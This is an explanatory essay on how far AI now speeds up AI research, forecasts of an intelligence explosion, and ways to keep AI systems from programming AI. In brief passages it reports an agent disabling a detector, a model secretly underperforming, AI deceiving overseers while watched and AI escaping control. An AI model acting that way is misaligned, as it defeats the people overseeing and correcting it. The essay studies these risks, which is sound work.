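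None of these figures directly measures speed. AI could do a quarter of the research and save very little time if that quarter was easy or if people had to wait for experiments anyway. More code also doesn't mean proportionally more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work. The extra code also has to be reviewed, and human review has become a bottleneck.

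METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that nothing else they did had become faster. In a simple economic model called Cobb–Douglas, the uplift is then:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa found that the uplift is between 2.7 and 3 both when other work is a bottleneck that limits the value of extra code and when code can easily replace other work. In the first case, researchers move time from coding to the other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI let them write perhaps 23 times as much per hour of coding, which would free a lot of time for everything else. In the second case, researchers code for most of the day, so about five times as much per hour is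 enough.

Code quality makes more difference. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early trials, developers with access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines, although the models have changed a lot since then. Using a middle value of 1.83 and allowing for smaller speed-ups on important code, Kwa gets an uplift of about two. People also ask AI for things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

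A researcher's uplift is larger than the gain in the company's pace of research, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which the pace is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5.

### Why people overestimate their own gains

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings, which it considers very unlikely. Anthropic also expected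 the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 shows how wrong developers' estimates of the time AI saves them can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did tasks with or without AI, as assigned at random. They expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, according to METR's summary on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics website, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

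This slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. It did not produce a reliable result, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time accurately when people ran several agents at once. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit.

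The 2025 trial is still useful evidence about self-reports. Developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average, and nobody has repeated the comparison with current tools.

METR has since identified another reason for caution, which is that AI can speed up work much more than it increases the work's value. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about both speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful the person's work had become). For instance, AI might help a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

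The median answer for speed was threefold, and the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4-fold and twofold. If the ratio of value to speed were the same at Anthropic, a fourfold gain in output would correspond to a roughly 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold gain in value. This conversion is crude because it applies one group's answers to a different group, but the result is close to Kwa's estimate from the code.

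Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR found public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded.

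Survey results also depend on the survey's wording and size. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for some earlier models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of the survey behind the February risk report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR thinks companies would learn more by asking managers about the value of their teams' work.

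### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have increased what researchers can do by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the necessary uplift is about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has four steps:

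1. Overall progress is about twice as fast as before, and AI is the main reason.
2. Progress comes from more training computation and from better algorithms. Growth in training computation hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because it isn't certain how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.
3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive.
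4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, it may need to be around 10.

The threefold figure in the second step assumes that computation and algorithms used to contribute equally, say one unit of progress each per year. Doubling the total means four units a year. Computation still adds one, so algorithms have to add three. If algorithms had already been responsible for two-thirds of the progress, they would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

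The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table below applies Cotra's second and third steps to several of METR's estimates. It leaves out the fourth step and assumes AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress compared with before | Uplift if algorithms used to provide half of progress | Uplift if they used to provide two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 | 2.6 |
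| 2 times | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 25 | 16 |

The third step depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which is the compute bottleneck again. Cotra's square root corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. With the more optimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, 2.58, an uplift of roughly 3 to 6 would make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers couldn't quite double the pace. So if METR is right that AI has caused most of a doubling, the most severe versions of the bottleneck are probably wrong.

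The fourth step is more of a judgement than a calculation, and Cotra says that the true uplift could be substantially higher or lower than ten. She compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. That is a greater uplift than giving every researcher nine assistants, who would need managing and would get in one another's way.

As a check, Cotra points out that Anthropic staff give a similar figure. In informal Slack polls in October, where they voted with emoji reactions, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR rightly treated these polls as very loose evidence, because people greatly overestimated their gains in 2025. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from the code is only a quarter of Cotra's. His figure covers only coding and an earlier period, so both could be right, but only if uplift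 rose very quickly over the summer.

### Algorithms and computing power

The right-hand column of the table may be closer to the truth. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If nearly all progress came from algorithms, they would need to improve only about twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra's third step would give an uplift of about four.

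According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some that were the best available at the time. He adds that public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. If so, outsiders have probably attributed to computation some gains that came from algorithms. If they overestimated computation by more for recent models than for older ones, algorithmic efficiency has grown faster than the estimates in the earlier section on mathematical models suggest, and the return to research is higher.

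However, Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with a final training run that uses a modest amount of computation, because the experiments that led to it can use far more. A small final run therefore doesn't show that a company could have found the algorithms with fewer chips.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of measurement, the trend in the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it has fallen over time at both companies. It is useful for forecasting how capable a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't include improvements from reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. It also doesn't separate the contribution of AI from that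 of people or chips. The curves therefore can't show whether AI has sped up OpenAI's research as much as METR thinks it has sped up Anthropic's.

### Whether the loop could sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research without making the feedback loop self-sustaining. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links and asks how METR's findings affect each one.

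Davidson thinks the first link, from better models to more research labour, is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in the amount of useful work that AI does. He changes his mind only slightly about the second link, from more labour to more total research effort. A doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims about the compute bottleneck, but he had always thought chips were more likely to become a limit later.

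The third link is from research effort back to better models. Some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, notably through reinforcement learning, rather than from more effort. If AI contributed little to the acceleration, this link must be stronger than expected, since something else caused the faster progress. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, though far from inevitable. He has changed his mind much more about how soon AI could fully automate AI research.

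METR's data can't show whether many new algorithms help only in very large training runs, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues discussed. Anthropic's training computation grew throughout the period METR studied, so AI labour never increased without computation increasing too.

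## What researchers and forecasters expect

METR's data cover only the recent past at one company, so predicting whether the feedback loop will grow into an intelligence explosion takes judgement. Well-informed people disagree about the date by a decade or more, though some of this disagreement is only apparent because they are predicting different events.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven of the 25 had written papers on the subject, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, and nine were academics. The rest worked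 at other technology companies or non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other AI risk. Participants in 17 interviews feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried about power, since the first company or country to automate its research might gain a permanent lead.

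Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI tools first speed up programming, then take over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally run whole projects. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, because a model can produce any number of ideas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested a year later had trouble judging which ideas were good.

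Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about limited computing power. At least 11 people must have regarded automated AI research as a serious risk while doubting that growth would be explosive.

In interviews, researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path through many small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers have seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong, and their managers encourage them to discuss self-improvement. Academics remember decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, and one said that raising the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress also tend to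 leave universities for the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Company researchers therefore have both the best evidence and the strongest reasons to be biased, and interviews can't separate the two effects.

Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 of 25.) Companies would not want to help competitors, and they might earn more by using scarce chips for research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Others replied that companies need revenue too badly to hold back their best models. If companies did keep these models to themselves, outsiders would have much less evidence about an intelligence explosion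 when they most needed it.

Participants also disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One objection was that the more precisely a rule defines the threshold, the less it captures the danger people are worried about. Several sceptics preferred requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI.

Two participants described milestones that can be checked. A company researcher assumed that the length of task AI can handle would keep doubling every four months. He or she thought 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings away, which would put them around spring 2027. A doctoral student wanted to see an AI system invent a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion weights. In Epoch AI's test in October 2026, the agents couldn't match a post-training method that people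 had already invented.

The study's counts are a rough guide at best, and the reasons participants gave are more informative. Only 14 per cent of the people invited agreed to take part, one author identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for some of the results.

A much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts asked directly about an intelligence explosion, but it dates from 2023. It defined an explosion as AI automating most research and development and so making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53 per cent of respondents thought this was at least 50 per cent likely. The definition did not specify when the change would begin, so someone who expected it in 2070 could have given the same answer as someone who expected it in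 2027.

### Forecasts with dates

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that people could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and that would do so completely autonomously.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

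In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chan and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper supplied some of the figures in the section on mathematical models, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

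| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI system builds a better version of itself without human help | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years of November 2026 |
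| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI carries out AI research projects that take months | Possibly by mid-2028 |

Clark's and Erdil's numbers share a deadline but don't necessarily conflict, because they are for different events. Clark's event doesn't require acceleration. A model might take a year to train a slightly better successor, and that successor might be no better at training the next one. Erdil's explosion requires rapid progress and an AI that surpasses every human expert. Someone could accept both numbers by believing that if AI trains its own successor by the end of 2028, there is a one-in-three chance of an explosion by then. Patel and Erdil are further apart, since Patel expects AI to match experts in every field ten years before Erdil's median date for full automation.

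### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, who correctly predicted the fall in the price of solar power, expects very fast AI progress but no explosion soon. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the argument in four points:

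- OpenAI's data show that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process.
- AI research has diminishing returns, so each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the last.
- Faster progress will therefore take exponentially more computing power and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest. He also thinks companies may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing down. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would greatly increase what AI can do. The question matters because a company could run millions of copies of an AI researcher long before it had one that was smarter than any human.

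Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith describes, found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude from a model of the feedback loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Later evidence counts against Naam's claim that progress isn't accelerating. Within six weeks of the claim, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and even Garicano and Imas accept that progress has accelerated somewhat. The point about diminishing returns is sound, but in the standard model growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. On the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, it would. Dong, writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn,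 points out that their tenfold speed-up would fit a year of today's progress into about five weeks.

Naam also estimates that the loop would have to be strengthened much more to sustain itself than Cunningham and colleagues' work implies. Their central figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Both estimates depend on uncertain measurements of algorithmic progress, and Naam says better data could change the conclusion.

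Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes a position between Naam and the optimists. In Tadepalli's model, software alone can drive an explosion only if AI models improve fast enough in both capability, the share of research tasks they can do, and efficiency, how cheaply they do the tasks they have already taken over. Faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. Capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline. An explosion happened in 49 per cent of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result.

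### Patel's reply to the sceptics

Patel gives the best answer to Naam's point about short research tasks. He argues that what AI can do now may be a poor guide to what it can do in two years, because progress in mathematics was sudden. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel attributes this to answers that a computer can check, which let a model practise thousands of times, and he thinks answers in AI research can be checked in the same way.

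The critic Cindy Wu objects that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because general intelligence has no standard measure and a system that optimises a poor substitute will learn to exploit it. Patel replies that researchers already have useful measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that advances found with a narrow measure often apply more broadly. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it proved just as useful for generating images.

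Patel also answers the objection that AI progress depends on data that only experts in other fields can supply. He and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter and generate text, which is work for AI researchers.

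This makes rapid progress in AI research plausible, but the comparison with mathematics has limits. A proof checker is fast and very hard to fool, while testing a training method can take weeks on expensive chips, and the result may not hold for a larger model. Epoch AI's agents also had clear scores, and that wasn't enough. Patel says today's models are worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he expects a later model to be good enough at AI research that a single year brings as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

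### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, the day after Naam's essay appeared, Chan and colleagues published their paper as a warning to governments. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the most influential machine learning researchers. Senior people at AI companies also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, Clark of Anthropic, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and Meta vice president. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

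Some researchers warn that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Society might not adapt in time, a small lead in AI could become a decisive one, and AI systems might escape human control, which they say could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," they write, "the window for action may close." They ask governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to slow or stop an explosion, and prepare society for its effects.

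*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the pioneers consider an explosion far from certain and list obstacles that sceptics also cite, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and long training runs. Their disagreement with Naam is therefore smaller than the headlines suggest. Even Erdil's estimate of 20 per cent would be a good reason to prepare for something this serious.

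Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the warning, saying that AI doesn't run out of control. The South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* reported both the warning and his response (Kim, 2026).

### How much these opinions are worth

Most of the people quoted here would benefit from being believed. Axios described Anthropic's announcements about self-improvement as partly "a positioning play", because the company has built its brand on being responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's report came out about two weeks before Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The timing matters because a company is worth more to investors if it seems close to an intelligence explosion.

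But commercial interests can favour either side. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so Huang has an obvious reason to dismiss fears that might lead to limits on AI. Warnings about extinction also make regulation more likely, so they are an odd way to advertise. Hinton no longer works for Google, so a salary there can't explain his opinion. How companies use their resources may be better evidence of what they believe. In the introduction to Naam's essay, Smith quotes a report that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called recursive self-improvement the company's top priority, ahead of models that sell. If so, OpenAI probably believes its own forecasts, though it could still be wrong.

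Selection bias is harder to correct for. People who think an intelligence explosion is likely are more inclined to study it, work at an AI company, accept an interview about it or sign a warning. Twenty-two eminent signatures show that some serious researchers hold this view, but not what share of researchers do. The same limit applies to a few well-argued sceptical essays.

Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that people who expect superintelligence soon deserve a hearing, partly because some of them have impressive forecasting records. A good record of predicting what models will be able to do next year is useful evidence, but it is weaker evidence about a feedback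 loop that nobody has yet seen run without people.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, is the best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion. In Field and colleagues' summary, AI is able to do research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027, then runs open-ended research by itself, and eventually improves itself faster than people can follow. Along the way, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI generates the data and practice tasks for its successors and develops a way of learning as efficient as a human's.

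The starting point of *AI 2027* looks roughly right. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision. Naam nevertheless argues that real-world progress looks nothing like the scenario, and the research agents tested in 2026 were still poor at open-ended questions, which agents in the scenario master within months. The scenario's boldest predictions are for 2027 and later, so nobody can check them yet. If the 2027 predictions fail, that will be evidence against the scenario's speed, but Patel's date of 2030 could still be right.

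## Keeping an AI system away from AI programming

One proposal for preventing an intelligence explosion is to keep AI systems from programming AI. If recursive self-improvement depends on that skill, a system without it might stay at a level people can oversee. It could still be better than anyone at diagnosing diseases or designing bridges, but it couldn't use those abilities to build a more capable successor. Of the six capabilities Bostrom lists, intelligence amplification is the natural one to withhold, because a system that is good enough at it can acquire the others.

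Ord gives several reasons for restricting self-improvement. Self-improvement would probably speed up AI development more than it would speed up safety research or society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps from one model to the next would leave no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause. A single AI system with bad goals could also deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

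Developers could keep a system away from AI programming in three ways:

- They could make sure it never learns the subject, by leaving AI research out of its training data, by removing the knowledge afterwards (called unlearning), or by training it for one narrow job, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero for board games.
- They could let it know the subject but give it no access to its weights, its training code or the computing power it would need for experiments.
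- They could design it not to modify itself, even if it has the knowledge and the means.

### Where each restriction breaks the loop

Suppose an AI system comes up with a better rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. It writes the rule into the training code and tests it on small models. The company then trains a large model with the rule and uses that model to develop the next idea. Each restriction affects different parts of these steps.

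| Step | Never taught AI programming | No access | Designed not to self-modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Stops ideas that depend on knowing how AI works | No effect | No effect on ideas about other systems |
| Code | Stops specialised AI code, but not ordinary programming | Stops the system from changing the training code itself | Stops changes to its own code |
| Experiment | Makes it hard to plan tests or interpret results | Stops the system from running any | Stops experiments on itself |
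| Training | Little effect if people run the training | Stops the system from starting a run or changing weights | Stops it from retraining itself, but perhaps not from training a successor |
| Deployment | No effect | Leaves people to decide which model goes into use | Stops it from replacing itself |

Blocking one step of self-improvement is enough to stop a system that works alone, but engineers can do the missing step. If a system without access describes its new rule to an engineer, the engineer can test the rule, and self-improvement continues, though more slowly.

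### Filtering biology out of training data

The best evidence that developers can keep a model ignorant of a subject comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch and kept text related to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them.

Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of those used in pretraining. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

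Testing whether a model is ignorant is hard. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard four-choice test of this kind of biology, so the researchers made two stricter versions. In one, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

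The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of the missing material. The filtering held up for up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after a model has learned the subject usually fail within a few hundred. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much for anyone with the right equipment. They think the bigger obstacle is finding good data, since the biology collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle doesn't exist for AI research, because a huge amount of it is freely available as papers and code.

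The filtered models could also answer questions correctly when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that search tools can supply missing knowledge in the same way. This could be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and opening it only to trusted users.

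Filtering has been less successful at changing how models behave. Models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that filters for whole fields of science or engineering have lasted better than filters for niche topics.

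AI programming requires both precise knowledge, such as how to train one model on thousands of chips, and general skill at programming, mathematics and designing experiments. The biology results suggest that a developer could filter out much of the knowledge, and that excluding AI research as a whole might be easier than excluding only the methods for building the most advanced models. They are a poor guide to whether a developer could filter out the general skill.

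The results also may not apply to much larger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the standard biology questions right, and their models were not competitive even with others of the same size. More encouragingly, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents became more effective with scale. Even an inaccurate filter could work well if it erred on the side of removing too much and the developer had enough computing power for pretraining. Token-level filtering would suit AI programming, because people often discuss it in documents that are mainly about something else.

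Filtering at companies is harder to judge. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found filtering ineffective in that model.

### Removing knowledge after training

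Unlearning is much cheaper than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that unlearning can make models substantially safer but also less useful for some beneficial purposes. But *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score straight after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is suppressed but still in the model.

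*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that no method of making a trained model forget data that takes little compute can reliably produce the model that training without the data would have produced. The outcome depends on the order in which the model learned things, and such methods don't use that information. A more targeted method, in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), searches for the parts of the network that a capability depends on and alters only those. This slowed relearning, but enough further training partly restored the capability.

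The developer would also have to prevent the model from learning AI programming later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* treats this as a broader problem than unlearning, because it includes stopping a released model from acquiring a capability it never had. The problem would be worst for a system that kept learning while in use, since ordinary programming work could teach it much of what the developer had left out.

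### Has anyone tried this with AI research?

In *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, the researcher Beren (2023) proposed leaving machine-learning papers and discussions of AI safety out of the training data, mainly to prevent deception rather than self-improvement. To behave well only while people were watching, a system would need to know that it was an AI in training, how training works, what its overseers were looking for and roughly how they inspect a model. It would find most of this hard to work out without AI research in its data.

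Beren guessed that removing two online forums and the machine-learning section of one archive of papers would get rid of about 80 per cent of the relevant text. That figure seems too high for AI programming, which also appears in public code, tutorials and university courses.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the idea. A good one would train two otherwise identical models, one with AI research in its data and one without, and compare them on tests like TasteVal. The models would have to be capable enough to do AI research, which makes the experiment very expensive. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that public research on filtering is rare because of the expense. She called the companies that could afford it "incredibly secretive", so one of them may have run such an experiment privately.

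Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method provides some accidental evidence, because the models that had probably seen the human paper did better than the others. But they were also newer, so we can't tell how much the paper helped.

### Limiting access and use

Several of the self-improving programs described earlier worked under access limits. The limits on the Darwin Gödel Machine didn't stop one of its agents from disabling a detector, so access limits have to cover everything the evaluation depends on, as well as the weights and training code.

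In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a related restriction on what users can get a model to do. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers, programs that check requests for risky topics, including frontier AI development such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. When they flag such a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. For developers who connect their own software to Fable 5, the default is to block the request and give a reason. Anthropic said it was worried about helping other companies build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards.

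The original version made Fable 5 less effective at such requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the plan quoted in Willison (2026). Researchers were outraged. Lambert called a model that secretly gets less intelligent "categorically misaligned", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic switched to the visible version within two days.

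The restriction's scope also drew complaints. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the line between frontier development and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry. Filters for other subjects have had similar trouble. When Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner.

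This restriction limits customers but leaves the feedback loop inside Anthropic intact. The company's staff used Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, for their AI research. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, suggests the motive may have been partly competitive, though it considers that legitimate too. Customers also didn't lose much, since Opus 4.8 was only slightly worse than the best human experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal.

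### Designing a system not to modify itself

Yudkowsky calls this kind of system a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" agent. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on a reference website that he helped to found, describes a powerful AI that runs algorithms people already understand. Its advantage might come from a very large cluster of computers instead of self-improvement, and its builders would monitor it continuously. If it could work out how to build nanotechnology, they would have an extremely powerful technology without an intelligence explosion. They could also avoid some difficult safety problems, such as making sure that a system's goals stay the same when it modifies itself.

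An AI system kept away from AI programming loses whatever it could have gained by improving itself. According to Arbital, nobody knows whether such a system could reach an important level of capability before an unrestricted one. This is one reason MIRI didn't limit its research to such designs.

An AI system might also improve itself even if its builders don't intend it to. Humans can't rewrite their own brains, but we invented calculators because we wanted to do arithmetic differently from our brains. An AI system might likewise build tools that let it think in ways its design doesn't, and its overseers might miss some of them. Arbital therefore suggests building a system that has little reason to want to think differently.

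A critic in the comments on Arbital doubted that self-modification is meaningfully different from AI systems doing AI design. AI developers already use powerful software, and the critic expected it to keep improving until human help no longer made a difference, with no obvious point at which self-improvement began. Refusing to use such tools would just mean choosing to develop AI more slowly, and it would work only if competitors did the same.

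A reply to the critic based the distinction on whether people still understand the system. Training a neural network could count as self-improvement, but the training algorithm stays the same and people know how it works. If AI systems start to invent new algorithms, people may lose that understanding, and the AI may not help them regain it. The reply gave the example of Eurisko, which improved itself to some extent but left every problem of control to Lenat.

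I think "known algorithm" is a useful standard, but today's language models only partly meet it. Their developers know the training algorithm but understand little of what the billions of weights encode, so they can't monitor a model's reasoning as fully as the proposal assumes.

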